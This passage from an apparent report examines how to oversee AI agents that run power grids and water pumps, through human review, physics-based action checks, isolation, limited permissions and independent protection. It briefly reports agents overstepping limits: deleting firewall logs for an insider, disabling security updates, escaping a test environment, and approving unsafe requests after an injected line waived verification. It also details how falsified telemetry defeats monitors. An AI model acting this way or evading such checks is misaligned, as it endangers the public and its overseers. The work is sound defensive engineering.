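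A less drastic remedy is to give reviewers fewer, more serious decisions. Suppose the electricity company sorts the 400 daily actions automatically and sends only the 20 riskiest to a reviewer, who now has 24 minutes for each. If the sorting catches 90% of the harmful actions, the other 0.2 a day go through unreviewed. A reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful actions sent for review misses another 0.18, so 0.38 a day get through in total. That is better than the tired reviewer's 0.8 but worse than the 0.2 of someone who could stay alert through all 400. Sorting therefore helps only if it improves the reviewer's attention enough to make up for the harmful actions it lets through.

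Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This is some evidence that people read plans more carefully, though they may also reject a plan simply because they want something different. The figures come from ordinary use, not from a test of whether people catch more dangerous actions when they review plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

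Reviewers also need information that does not come from the agent. If the town's import meter reads 5 MW low, a reviewer who sees only that meter will accept the same unsafe schedule as the agent. A separate meter would reveal the difference. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors, such as voltage or vibration readings, and against their own senses. They give no figures for how many more errors this would catch. Likewise, in the peer review that AWS made mandatory after its December 2025 interruption, a second engineer who inspects the live system can notice more than one who reads the first engineer's description.

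The system has to be designed so that people have time to refuse a request. The agent could show the decision deadline beside each request and send requests early enough for someone to investigate. Mussi and colleagues describe calculating this deadline as part of grid operations, but they do not test whether displaying it improves decisions. The operator also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. Maintenance can wait for approval, but an overloaded line needs an automatic response that does not depend on it.

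Designers can also make an interface slow the reviewer down. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* describes cognitive forcing functions, which are prompts meant to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. For example, the reviewer might have to estimate the load on the remaining line before seeing the agent's figure. Researchers have studied such prompts in AI-assisted decisions, but those studies do not establish how well the prompts would work in a control room after hundreds of requests.

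Bainbridge suggests that operators practise by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by using a simulator if that is impractical. She cites experiments in which simple pictures were enough to teach people to recognise some faults, although recognition alone did not prepare them for unknown ones. Mussi and colleagues propose keeping people active by making the operator a "director" who gives instructions to several agents, but they say real examples of such close collaboration are limited.

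*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes exercises in which an AI system makes deliberate errors and operators have to find them by checking other data. It gives a hypothetical military example but does not report a trial. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Holding the drills on a simulator might avoid this, since operators would not see these errors in the live system.

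More training and stricter procedures can also backfire. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea of an irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to these remedies. For example, an approver who has to complete a checklist for each of 400 daily requests could end up clicking through the checklists without reading them.

Organizations that run infrastructure could test such changes on their own staff before relying on them. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this on a simulated power grid, where software recommends how to prepare for the loss of a component. The method measures how long the operator takes, how many changes the operator makes, and how far the grid remains outside its operating limits. It also uses a questionnaire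 to measure trust, and records heart rate variability, which falls as mental workload rises. The pilot had only one participant, so it doesn't show how operators in general behave. A larger trial could include a few deliberately bad recommendations and measure how many of these the operators catch, and whether a separate meter or a longer deadline helps.

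## Checking each action against a model of the physical system

A reviewer with 72 seconds for each request may not have time to work out where the power will go after a line opens, but a computer can calculate this for a small grid in less than a millisecond. An action check is an automatic test, outside the agent, that uses such a calculation to predict the effect of each proposed action and then releases or blocks it. Its main purpose is to stop valid commands whose physical effects the agent has overlooked (action blindness).

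### The release rule

TwinGridShield, which Rafy described in August 2026, is a simple action check for power grids. The agent has no credentials for the equipment, so it can only propose commands. Each proposal goes through four steps:

1. The agent fills in a typed command, a form with fixed fields. It can change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers' demand, or do nothing.
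2. The software checks that the command is valid, which means that the equipment exists and every number is in its permitted range.
3. A network model starts from the latest estimate of the grid's state and calculates the state that would follow the command.
4. The software releases the command only if the predicted state belongs to the safe set, which contains every state that satisfies the operating limits.

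As a formula, the rule is

G(*x*, *a*) = 1[valid command] · 1[f(*x*, *a*) in S].

The estimated state is *x*, the proposed action is *a*, the network model is f, and the safe set is S. G equals 1 if the statements in both brackets are true, and 0 otherwise. When G is 0, the software sends nothing to the equipment. It lists the limits that the command would break and refers the matter to a person or a separately certified controller. It also keeps a log in which each entry depends on the one before, so changes to old entries are detectable.

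In the town with two power lines, a command to open line 2 while imports are at 110 MW gives a G of 0, because in the model line 1 would then carry the full 110 MW, above its 100 MW rating. With imports at 60 MW, the same command gives a G of 1.

Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside the safe set if every command passes through the check, the equipment acts only on released commands, and the model exactly predicts every quantity the limits refer to. The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from these assumptions. An operator can try to secure the first two by controlling who has access to the equipment, but cannot fully secure the third, because every model of a grid is an approximation.

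The proof also covers only the limits included in the safe set. Rafy's set requires the grid to stay connected, lines and generators to stay within their ratings, and disconnected demand to stay small. It leaves out the single-failure (N-1) rule, so the check would allow the schedule in which the town imports all 180 MW. Engineers could add the rule by making the model simulate the loss of each component after every proposed action, but the check would then take longer.

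Blocking a command can also be unsafe. Suppose one line has already tripped, the other is carrying 180 MW, and the agent can cut imports by only 40 MW at a time. The first cut would leave 140 MW on the line, which is still above its rating, so the rule as written would block a command that helps. A check on a working grid would need an exception for emergencies, perhaps one that allows any command that reduces an overload without creating another.

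### Why the check is separate from the agent

*Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) gives some reasons not to rely on an LLM to check its own plan, though doing so could save a developer effort. Four LLM agents did well overall on three planning tasks, but when they studied the loss of power lines, they ranked cost above feasibility because the prompt mentioned cost first. In an infeasible case, no schedule satisfies all the limits. This can mean a blackout, which any power engineer would consider worse than a higher bill. The rule G does not depend on the wording of the agent's prompt. One of the four agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6, needed the fewest steps but missed a critical line failure.

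*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) applies the same principle to an assistant for transmission control rooms. The LLM can use only tools on an approved list, for a limited number of steps, and an operator has to approve any action with side effects. To include a figure in an answer, the LLM has to point to a calculated result, and the software inserts the number. An operator could therefore replace the LLM without rewriting the rules. These rules do not predict what an approved command will do to the grid, so they do not replace a physical check.

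Such checks are still uncommon among grid agents. Rojas and colleagues rate the verification in Grid-Agent as partial and in GridMind as implicit, while their own system has an explicit check and a safe way to fail. Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed four fields, including power systems and communication networks, and found little integration of formal verification and runtime monitoring in any of them.

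### TwinGridShield's results

Rafy tested TwinGridShield on the IEEE 14-bus network, a small research model with 20 lines and transformers. Half of the 1,000 trials represented an agent under attack. Rafy did not use a language model. In the 500 attack trials, a random source set to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time produced 421 unsafe proposals. That count therefore does not measure how often a real agent would propose something dangerous.

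Software that checked only the form of each command released all 421 unsafe commands, because they were all correctly formed. A filter that looked for suspicious phrases in the agent's input released 210. TwinGridShield released none of them, blocked no safe commands, and typically took 0.18 milliseconds to decide.

Zero out of 421 is weaker evidence than it seems, as Rafy acknowledges. The same network model, readings and line ratings determined both which commands counted as unsafe and which ones the check blocked. The result shows that the software applies its rule correctly, but not that the rule keeps a real grid safe.

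Rafy therefore ran another test in which the check's information was wrong. The table gives the percentage of unsafe commands that it accepted.

| Error in the check's information | 5% error | 10% error | 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each load misread by up to this amount | 1.94% | 4.02% | 5.63% |
| Every true line rating below the modelled one by this amount | 10.24% | 16.85% | 30.09% |

Errors in the loads did less harm because some were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out. The errors in the ratings all made them too high, so the check can miss overloads. If the town's records rate each line at 100 MW but the true rating is 80 MW, the check will accept any command that puts between 80 and 100 MW on a line.

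An operator could protect against this by treating every line's rating as 20% lower than recorded, but would then lose a fifth of the capacity of every line whose recorded rating is correct.

### How wrong real ratings are

Ratings on real grids can be wrong by more than 20%. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which enforces reliability standards, penalised a group of utilities owned by Avangrid for inaccurate ratings (NERC, 2023). Avangrid had found errors at 119 of its 704 facilities and had to reduce the ratings of 54 by 2% to 70%. NERC dates most of the violations back to 2007. It attributes them to causes including poor coordination between departments and a lack of checks when the company moved from a manually maintained database to new software.

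These errors are less uniform than those in Rafy's test, which lowered every rating at once. About 8% of Avangrid's facilities had a rating that was too high, so the 30.09% figure probably overstates the risk for a typical command, though it may understate the risk for a command that involves equipment with a 70% error.

None of the wrong ratings had led Avangrid to operate equipment above its correct limit in the previous three years. An optimiser that runs equipment up to its recorded limit might not leave the same margin. Even without an optimiser, some equipment has exceeded its true rating. *American Electric Power Service Corporation (AEP), FERC Docket No. NP18-6*, a summary of another penalty by the law firm White & Case, describes three transformers whose ratings were too high for two years because a database omitted two sections of connecting equipment. One transformer exceeded its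 corrected emergency rating 3.6% of the time, and another did so 2.2% of the time.

The check can also stop working. Bangor Daily News' *CMP's parent company fined $450,000 for reliability violations* (2019) reports that Central Maine Power once went more than an hour without a real-time assessment of its transmission system, though no harm resulted. An agent that sends a command every five minutes would send a dozen unchecked commands in an hour, so the checking software should block commands whenever it cannot make a fresh prediction.

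A bug in a check can have the same effect as having no check. This happened at Facebook in October 2021, though no AI agent was involved. According to Facebook (2021), a maintenance command meant to measure spare capacity instead disconnected the company's data centres around the world. Facebook had a tool that audits such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

### When the agent and the check share a mistake

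Suppose a grid operator has told the owners of many solar panels on one street to limit how much power they export, and an agent proposes to relax the limit. More export raises the local voltage, which engineers express as a multiple of its intended value. The highest permitted voltage is 1.050, or 5% above the intended value, and the network model predicts that the extra export will add 0.012.

The operator does not measure the voltage at every house, so software estimates it from the available readings and from records of how the network is connected. The agent and the check both use this estimate.

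| | Using the shared estimate | Using an independent meter |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage before the action | 1.030 | 1.041 |
| Predicted rise | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Voltage after the action | 1.042 | 1.053 |
| Decision at a limit of 1.050 | Approve | Refuse |

If the estimate of 1.030 is wrong and the meter is right, the agent proposes an action that breaks the limit and the check approves it. The check's calculation is correct, but it starts from the same wrong estimate the agent used. A second check that started from 1.030 would also approve the action.

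*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, November 2026) measured how much this matters, using 1,654 requests to raise solar export on the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a model of a local network, with 26 solar systems. Xia simulated the true grid separately from the operator's model of it, so a check could follow its own rule perfectly and still be wrong. The requests were deliberately difficult, and every safe one brought the voltage to within 1% of the limit.

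The conventional check in this study predicted voltages with a power-flow calculation and ran a standard test for readings that contradict one another. With accurate data, the check approved 3% of unsafe requests. When Xia falsified the readings that the solar systems send to the operator, the check approved 95% of the 147 unsafe requests, and the standard test rarely detected a problem.

Xia's alternative check also reads four customers' smart meters, which do not rely on the falsified telemetry. It adds the predicted rise to each reading, as in the right-hand column of the example. If every total is within the limit, it carries out a quarter or half of the request and compares the actual rise with the predicted one before carrying out the rest. This check approved 3.1% of unsafe requests, none of them with a voltage above 1.055, but it refused 22% of safe requests when the data were accurate.

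The next table also covers an accidental error. A local network usually has three live conductors, called phases, and the records may assign a solar power system to the wrong one.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved with false telemetry | Unsafe requests approved with a wrong phase record | Safe requests refused with accurate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Conventional, limit lowered by 0.5% | 71% | 13% | 51% |
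| Conventional, limit lowered by 1% | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Conventional, with the solar systems read again | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Four independent meters | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Four independent meters and a trial step | 3% | 12% | 22% |

Reading the solar systems again barely helps, because they return the same false values. Lowering the limit helps, but it also blocks harmless requests. In the street example, the operator would have to lower the limit by more than 0.008 to stop the false approval at 1.042, and would then refuse every harmless request that ended between 1.042 and 1.050.

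### How to use an independent meter

How a check uses meter readings also affects which requests it approves. One version that only looked for disagreement between the meters and the estimate still approved 58% of unsafe requests under false telemetry. Suppose the estimated voltage in the street is 1.037 and the meter reads 1.041. The gap of 0.004 is not much more than the meter's ordinary error of about 0.003, so it may not raise an alarm. If the request would raise the voltage by 0.012, the estimate gives a final voltage of 1.049, which is acceptable. A check that adds the same rise to the meter reading gets 1.053 and refuses the request.

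Feeding the meter readings into the software that estimates the voltages is also less effective than the direct calculation. When Xia set both methods to refuse about the same share of safe requests, the software-based method approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct calculation. The software blends the four good readings with many false ones, and the good readings typically corrected only about a sixth of the error.

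Most of the mistaken refusals come from small errors in the meters. For example, a request that would raise the voltage from 1.037 to 1.049 is safe, but if the meter reads 0.002 too high, the check predicts 1.051 and refuses it. The version without the trial step refused 56% of the safe requests that ended within 0.25% of the limit and only 1% of those that ended at least 0.75% below it. More accurate meters would reduce both mistaken refusals and mistaken approvals. Adding more meters has a mixed effect. With sixteen, the full check approved only 0.2% of unsafe requests but refused 37% of safe ones.

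Xia's check sends each refused request to a person. If an agent made 400 safe requests a day, all as close to the limit as those in the study, a 22% refusal rate would send 88 of them to the control room. A grid with plenty of spare capacity would have far fewer refusals, but an agent that minimises cost tends to work close to the limits, where the check refuses most often. The check also can't be used in emergencies, because reading the meters on demand takes minutes.

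The 3.1% comes from false data that Xia designed to defeat the conventional check. When Xia tailored the false data to the new check, 87% of unsafe requests got through, because the model relied partly on the solar systems' reports to predict the voltage rise. Xia then changed the model to calculate the rise from the operator's own settings, and the figure fell to 20%. A check therefore needs independent evidence for its prediction as well as for the present voltage. A different method of attack might get more than 20% of unsafe requests through.

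### Wrong records without an attacker

Record errors led to fewer unsafe approvals than false telemetry did, but the independent meters were less effective against record errors. For example, if a cable's record is wrong, the check may calculate that the extra export will raise the voltage by 0.012 when it will actually raise it by 0.020. With an accurate meter reading of 1.034, the check predicts 1.046 and approves the export, but the voltage would reach 1.054.

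The trial step can catch this. Applying half the request should raise the voltage by 0.006, but the meter shows a rise of 0.010, so the check blocks the rest. The voltage during the trial is 1.044, which is still safe. With a smaller trial, the difference may be too small to distinguish from the meter's noise.

In Xia's study, the full check reduced unsafe approvals from 24% to 10% when the cable records were wrong, and from 12% to 3% when a solar system's voltage control was off but the records showed it as on. Wrong phase records were the hardest to deal with, because the software also uses them to assign each smart meter to a phase. Errors in these records therefore affected how the software interpreted the meter data, even though the meters were independent of the falsified telemetry.

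Larger record errors can be easier to catch. When the records showed a switch in the wrong position, the conventional check approved no unsafe requests, but it also refused every safe one and would have kept doing so until someone corrected the record.

### Agents that can read the meters themselves

Xia also tested whether LLM agents would find the false data without a compulsory check. Three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) received the same false estimates as the conventional check but could also choose to read smart meters, which they did in at least 89% of cases. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with falsified telemetry caused a violation.

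When a sentence added to the request said that verification was not required, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. Opus approved none. The compulsory check would have prevented all three violations. The agents were also more cautious than necessary, allowing only 68% to 76% of the extra export that was safe. A simple program that trusted the estimate, combined with Xia's check, allowed 96%.

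In a further experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could choose whether to call the check as a tool. Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because almost all the remaining violations came from requests that the check had wrongly approved. This is some evidence that an agent with a good check will use it voluntarily, but the experiments used one family of models and about 50 cases per condition. Requiring the check reduced safe export by only 2 to 5 percentage points, so an operator has little reason to leave the choice to the agent.

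Rafy's and Xia's papers are each a simulation study by a single author. They are better evidence of how an action check can fail than of how often it would fail in service, because each author chose the errors in the simulation. Neither check has yet been tested on a working grid.

### Failures that an action check misses

A power-flow calculation predicts the state a grid will settle into, but not what happens before it settles. If three companies switch on 300,000 car chargers at once, every line may stay within its rating while the frequency falls far enough in a few seconds to disconnect customers. Xia's study used snapshots of the settled grid, so it would not show such a fall. TwinGridShield uses a simplified calculation that also leaves out voltages, so it could not have checked the request to export more solar power. Rafy also excludes cascades from its scope.

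A series of actions can be unsafe even if each one passes the check. Suppose a water tank must hold at least 200 cubic metres, and it holds 600 at four in the afternoon. Electricity is expensive, so the agent leaves the pumps off and the tank loses 100 cubic metres an hour. A check that predicts the level one hour ahead approves this each time, because the tank stays above 200 and still holds 300 at seven. Customers then start to use 300 cubic metres an hour, while the pumps can supply only 150 at full power. By eight the tank is down to 150, and no command at seven could have kept it above 200.

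For this reason, *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) treats agent safety as a sequential decision problem. The check on the tank would have to cover the next several hours, which requires a demand forecast as well as a model of the tank. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a task can be unsafe as a whole even if software blocks every action that is unsafe on its own.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) describes an office computing agent that reads an internal document containing passwords and then sends an email. Each action is allowed, but together they may leak the passwords. In the electricity company, an agent might delete an old backup to free disk space and later delete the dispatch database in order to rebuild it. The two deletions could leave the company with no copy of its records, though either might be acceptable alone.

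A prediction can also go out of date before the command takes effect. In AWS's October 2025 outage, a program was delayed and its check went out of date in this way. The software could handle one command at a time and repeat the prediction just before releasing each one, but this would slow down an operator with many agents.

These checks require a usable model of the physical system, which water networks often have. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) proposes a system for Jordan that uses established hydraulic software to calculate pressures, flows and tank levels, and flags any pressure outside a set range. So far the system only monitors the network and writes reports, but the same calculation could test a proposed valve or pump command.

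Most IT administration has no comparable model. It is easy to predict that a command will delete a table from the dispatch database, but much harder to predict that the control room will then be unable to tell which lines its crews are working on. That depends on how people and other programs use the table, and perhaps nobody has written that down. Even with a perfect model of the computers, the company would still have to define which of their states are safe.

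Narrow parts of this work can be modeled precisely. Formal methods can prove mathematically that a design meets its specification, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that AWS plans to use them even for systems such as the one behind the 2025 outage. That system does one well-defined job, while an agent that answers help-desk tickets may have to do a different one each time. For a deletion, the electricity company could use a simpler rule that doesn't require predicting the consequences, such as refusing the command unless a recent copy of the data exists where the agent cannot reach it.

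## Isolation, limited permissions and independent protection

Operators can also set up barriers that, unlike an action check, don't depend on predicting what a command will do. Isolation limits which systems an agent can reach over the network. Limited permissions restrict what it can do in those systems. Independent protection forces equipment into a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit, whatever the agent has commanded.

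Suppose a water utility uses an LLM agent to schedule its pumps. Three pumps, each moving 50 cubic metres an hour, lift treated water into a hilltop tank that supplies a town. The tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and should never fall below 200. The agent's task is to fill it when electricity is cheap. For this it needs only the tank level, the condition of the pumps, forecasts of demand and prices, and a way to deliver a schedule.

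### Network zones and one-way data

On a flat network, every computer can send messages to every other. An agent that should only read the tank level could also send commands to the chlorine controller. Engineers therefore divide networks into zones, separated by firewalls that pass only the kinds of traffic on an approved list. They often add a buffer zone, called a demilitarised zone or DMZ, between the OT network and the business network so that no message goes directly from one to the other.

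In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of OT without giving the AI system lasting access into it. At the water utility, a program inside OT could copy the latest readings every minute to a second database in the buffer zone, where the agent reads them. If the agent overloads this copy with queries or deletes it, the pumps and the original records are unaffected.

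A firewall can enforce the one-way flow, but a mistaken setting can reverse it. A data diode enforces it in hardware, for example with an optical fibre that has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (January 2026), produced by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with agencies from six other countries, points out that a diode guarantees only the direction of the data. An incorrect tank-level reading can still pass through it.

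One-way transfer is enough for an agent that only advises, because a person can read the recommended schedule and enter it in the control room.

### The path in

An agent that acts by itself needs a way to send its decisions to OT. NCSC advises that monitoring, analytics and business systems should "observe and analyse, not command or alter operations". The pump agent goes against this advice because it both analyses prices and decides when the pumps run.

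The utility can still restrict the path. NCSC recommends that every connection start from inside OT. The agent would leave its schedule in the buffer zone, and a small, fixed program inside OT would collect it every half hour and pass it to the pump controller. The firewall could then block all incoming connections, so the agent could not explore the OT network or send a command directly to a pump.

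A bad schedule, such as one that leaves all three pumps off through the evening, would still travel along the approved path. But the utility can restrict the schedule's form to one on-or-off value per pump for each half hour of the next day, which makes exactly 144 values. NCSC advises operators to compare incoming data with a description of the permitted structure and values, and to reject everything else. The program would therefore reject a chlorine setpoint, because the permitted format doesn't include one.

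A second data diode pointing inwards would not solve the problem. The NCSC advises against pairing diodes this way when ordinary software on the trusted side has to process whatever arrives.

### Connections that undo isolation

Operators often weaken the isolation of their systems by adding connections later. A pump manufacturer may want remote access for repairs, and an AI supplier may run its model in the cloud. The French aeration software, for example, depends on an outside company. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. They suggest that operators ask suppliers whether a product can run on site, and specify in the contract when the operator can switch off its AI features.

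For remote repairs, the technician can connect to a jump host, a closely guarded computer in the buffer zone that is the only way in. The utility can open the connection for an agreed period. A four-hour visit once a month leaves the connection open about 0.5% of the time. Limiting the connection time works less well for a cloud agent, whose supplier needs a constant connection.

Operators also come to depend on permanent connections. NCSC tells them to ask what would happen to critical processes if a link failed. If the pump agent sends a full day's schedule each time, the controller can keep running the pumps for up to 24 hours without the agent. If the agent sent each start and stop separately, the pumps would have no instructions as soon as the link failed.

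Even isolation built specifically to contain AI agents can fail, as it did in an OpenAI test environment in July 2026. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy argues in POWER magazine that infrastructure operators should treat such escapes as near misses.

### What the pump agent may do

Zero trust is a security approach in which nobody gets access merely by being inside the network. The system checks who is asking and what they want to do. In April 2026 CISA, the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*. It focuses mainly on intruders, but the same restrictions apply to an agent that makes a mistake.

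One of their recommendations is particularly useful here. Operators can set separate read and write permissions for individual data points inside a PLC, so permission to change a pump's schedule need not include permission to change anything else in the same controller. The agent's full list might look like this:

| System or data | Agent's access | Who or what controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Tank level, flows, condition of the pumps | Read a copy outside OT | A program inside OT sends the copy |
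| Electricity prices, demand forecasts, maintenance plans | Read | Suppliers and utility staff |
| Pump schedule for the next 24 hours | Write | The program inside OT checks and applies it |
| Log of the agent's actions | None | A separate logging server |
| Original operating records and backups | None | A separate administrator |
| Chlorine dosing, valves, controller programs | None | Control room staff and engineers |
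| Protection settings and resets | None | Engineers on site |
| Accounts, permissions, network rules | None | Security staff |

Anything missing from the list is forbidden, so the utility can work out the worst the agent could do even without knowing how it reasons. The agent could run the pumps at the wrong times, which might waste money, overfill the tank or leave the town short of water. But it could not poison the water, erase the records or give itself more access.

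### Identities, credentials and deletion

The agent also needs its own identity. If it used an engineer's account, it would have all the engineer's permissions, as Kiro did at AWS, and the utility could not withdraw them without locking out the engineer. The log would attribute the agent's actions to the engineer. CISA and its partners recommend giving the AI an identity in the logs distinct from those of people and ordinary machines.

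In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It gives more detailed advice on permissions and recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete. The pump agent, for example, might receive a new credential for each schedule, valid for two minutes. With 48 schedules a day, it would have a working credential for 96 of the day's 1,440 minutes.

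Credentials that expire quickly limit what a thief can do with a stolen one. Expiry also removes permissions left over from earlier jobs, which matters more for preventing accidents. For example, an agent given permission to empty a test folder on Monday can't use it by mistake on Tuesday if it has expired by then. But expiry doesn't prevent mistakes the agent makes while the credential is valid.

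ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn against checking permissions only once, when a system starts. Suppose that at noon the control room withdraws the agent's permission to run pump 2 because a mechanic is about to open it. If the software last checked the agent's permissions at 8 a.m., it may still accept a schedule from the agent that starts the pump. A careful mechanic would also lock off the power, but the software should still check the agent's permissions for every request.

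The agencies assign reading and acting to different agents, a "Reader" and an "Actuator". The pump system goes further because its actuator is the fixed program inside OT rather than an agent. The LLM never holds a credential for the pump controller.

Deletion needs the strictest controls because it can be impossible to undo. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs updates to also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes them because its permissions allow it, even though the insider's do not. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any deletion of critical records. They also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

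At the electricity company with the slow dispatch screen, this would mean the agent could report a full disk but not delete the data filling it. The screen would stay slow until an administrator responded, but that would do much less harm than losing the list of switched-off lines.

### Old equipment and emergencies

Many controllers are too old to enforce such a list. Most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, according to CISA's zero trust guide, so a controller may act on any correctly formed message that reaches it. It cannot check whether the message came from the scheduling program or an engineer's laptop. Staff may also all share one account.

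The utility can put a modern gateway in front of the old controller. The gateway reads each message, distinguishes requests to read from commands to write, and passes only commands that change the pump schedule. This works if every message goes through the gateway, but a laptop plugged in behind it can still send anything. NCSC regards network controls around obsolete equipment as temporary and advises operators to set a date for replacing it. However, controllers can stay in service for decades, so these controls may stay in place for a long time.

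Strict permissions can also delay staff in an emergency. If the scheduling program fails during a fire, staff need to start the pumps without waiting for an administrator to approve a new role. CISA's guide calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and recommends accounts that bypass the usual restrictions for a short time. NCSC wants any attempt to use such an account to set off the most serious alarm. The pump agent should not have access to one, because one mistaken judgement that an emergency had begun would remove all its limits.

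### Five categories of risk

The May 2026 guidance covers more than permissions. ASD's ACSC and its partners sort the risks of agents into five categories:

| Category | One of the agencies' examples |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts, and an attacker who takes over one minor tool gains all of it |
| Design and configuration | A system keeps relying on a permission it checked only at start-up |
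| Behaviour | An agent that has to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | Several agents keep handing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their scattered logs hide which one caused it |

Limited permissions deal most directly with the first two categories. They also help with bad behaviour, since an agent without permission to change updates can't disable them. But they don't prevent an agent from pursuing its goal badly through the actions it is allowed to take. With only permission to write a schedule, the pump agent could still minimise the electricity bill by leaving the tank nearly empty before a busy evening.

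The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to extend their access gradually. Until security practices and standards mature, they recommend putting resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. The guidance gives no figures for how many errors these measures prevent, so the advice is expert judgement rather than a tested result.

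Some existing uses don't fit this advice well. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian Agent, for example, already adjusts a live mobile network. K-water's control of chlorine isn't low-risk either, but it doesn't rely on an LLM, and the agencies were writing mainly about LLM agents.

The agencies suggest judging each action by its likely impact and reversibility. An operator can switch a pump back on within minutes, but can't undo the harm once people have drunk over-chlorinated water. Pump scheduling might therefore count as low-risk if something other than the agent ensures that the pumps restart in time. The utility may not need an LLM for this job, since a conventional optimiser can calculate a pump schedule and the agencies recommend considering simpler alternatives.

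### Protection that ignores the agent

A protection system measures the process and acts on it by its own means. A protective relay on a power line measures the current and opens a circuit breaker if the current stays too high for too long. In the town with two power lines, the relay would disconnect an overloaded line whatever the agent had scheduled. Process plants use safety instrumented systems, which combine a sensor, a simple logic unit and a valve or switch that brings the process to a safe state.

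At the water utility, engineers could wire a float switch in the tank directly to the pump motors. When the water falls to the level of the switch, all three pumps start, regardless of the schedule. The engineers have to place the switch high enough that the pumps start in time. If *r* is the reserve, *d* the highest demand, *p* the rate of pumping and *t* the length of the busy period, the switch belongs at

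L = *r* + (*d* − *p*)*t*.

Suppose evening demand reaches 300 cubic metres an hour for three hours, while the pumps can supply 150. To preserve a reserve of 200 cubic metres, the switch must start the pumps when the tank falls to 200 + (300 − 150) × 3 = 650 cubic metres. Even if an agent left every pump off, the switch would start them in time to preserve the reserve. Unlike an action check, the float switch works without a forecast of that evening's demand, because engineers set its level for the worst evening they expect.

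If the utility also wants to allow for the failure of one pump, *p* falls to 100 and the switch moves up to 800 cubic metres. This protection has a price:

| Protection | Pumps start automatically at | Storage the agent can use to save money |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 800 cubic metres |
| Float switch, all pumps working | 650 cubic metres | 350 cubic metres |
| Float switch, one pump out of service | 800 cubic metres | 200 cubic metres |

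The strictest setting leaves the agent only a quarter of the storage it would otherwise have for moving consumption to hours when electricity is cheap. Putting containment before efficiency, as the agencies prefer, would mean accepting higher electricity bills in this case.

### Keeping protection independent

CISA and its partners write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can produce plausible but false information. The pump agent should therefore not decide whether a signal from the float switch is genuine, and it should not be able to move or disable the switch. It also should not be able to reset a pump that protection has stopped, because an agent trying to fill the tank might restart the pump repeatedly, damaging it a little more each time.

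Protection, like an action check, needs its own measurements. If the tank's electronic level sensor sticks at 900 cubic metres, the agent will leave the pumps off, but a separate float will still fall with the water. The float can also jam, so staff have to test it regularly.

Control systems and safety systems also need to be separated, and the zero trust guide from CISA and other US agencies recommends putting them in different network zones. The guide's list of malware built for OT includes Trisis, which targeted a safety system, so attackers do look for ways to reach these systems. An agent could cause similar harm unintentionally if it worked on an engineering computer that could reprogram both systems.

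### When protection cuts the service

Protection often works by switching something off, which can interrupt the service people depend on. Running without water can quickly damage a pump, so each pump at the utility also has a pressure switch that stops it when its inlet supply runs low. The pressure switch has to override the float switch, which would otherwise keep starting pumps that have no water to move.

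Suppose the treatment works reduces its output for cleaning, but the agent has an outdated maintenance plan and runs all three pumps anyway. Pressure at the inlet falls, and the pressure switches stop the pumps just as the evening peak begins. If the tank holds 650 cubic metres and demand is 300 an hour, the tank falls to its reserve in an hour and a half and is empty 40 minutes later. The town loses its water even though every protective device has worked correctly. But the pumps can restart as soon as the treatment works recovers, whereas replacing three damaged pumps might take weeks.

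The choice is harder when the protection itself may be faulty. CISA's guide suggests that if an operator detects an intruder in the safety network, shutting down the process can limit the harm to financial loss. This reasoning suits a factory better than a water utility, where a shutdown may cut off water to hospitals and fire hydrants. A utility that suspects a fault in its protection might do better to keep pumping and station staff at the tank and pumps to watch the levels in person.

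## Switching the agent off and running by hand

An operator that stops trusting an agent can withdraw it and return to the fallback, the conventional automation or manual operation that does the job without it. Stopping an office program usually does little harm because the work can wait, but a town needs water continuously. Shutting down an agent stops further commands but doesn't reverse the effects of earlier ones. If the pump agent has left all three pumps off when a technician shuts it down, the pumps stay off while the town keeps drawing water from the tank.

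### How long the operator has

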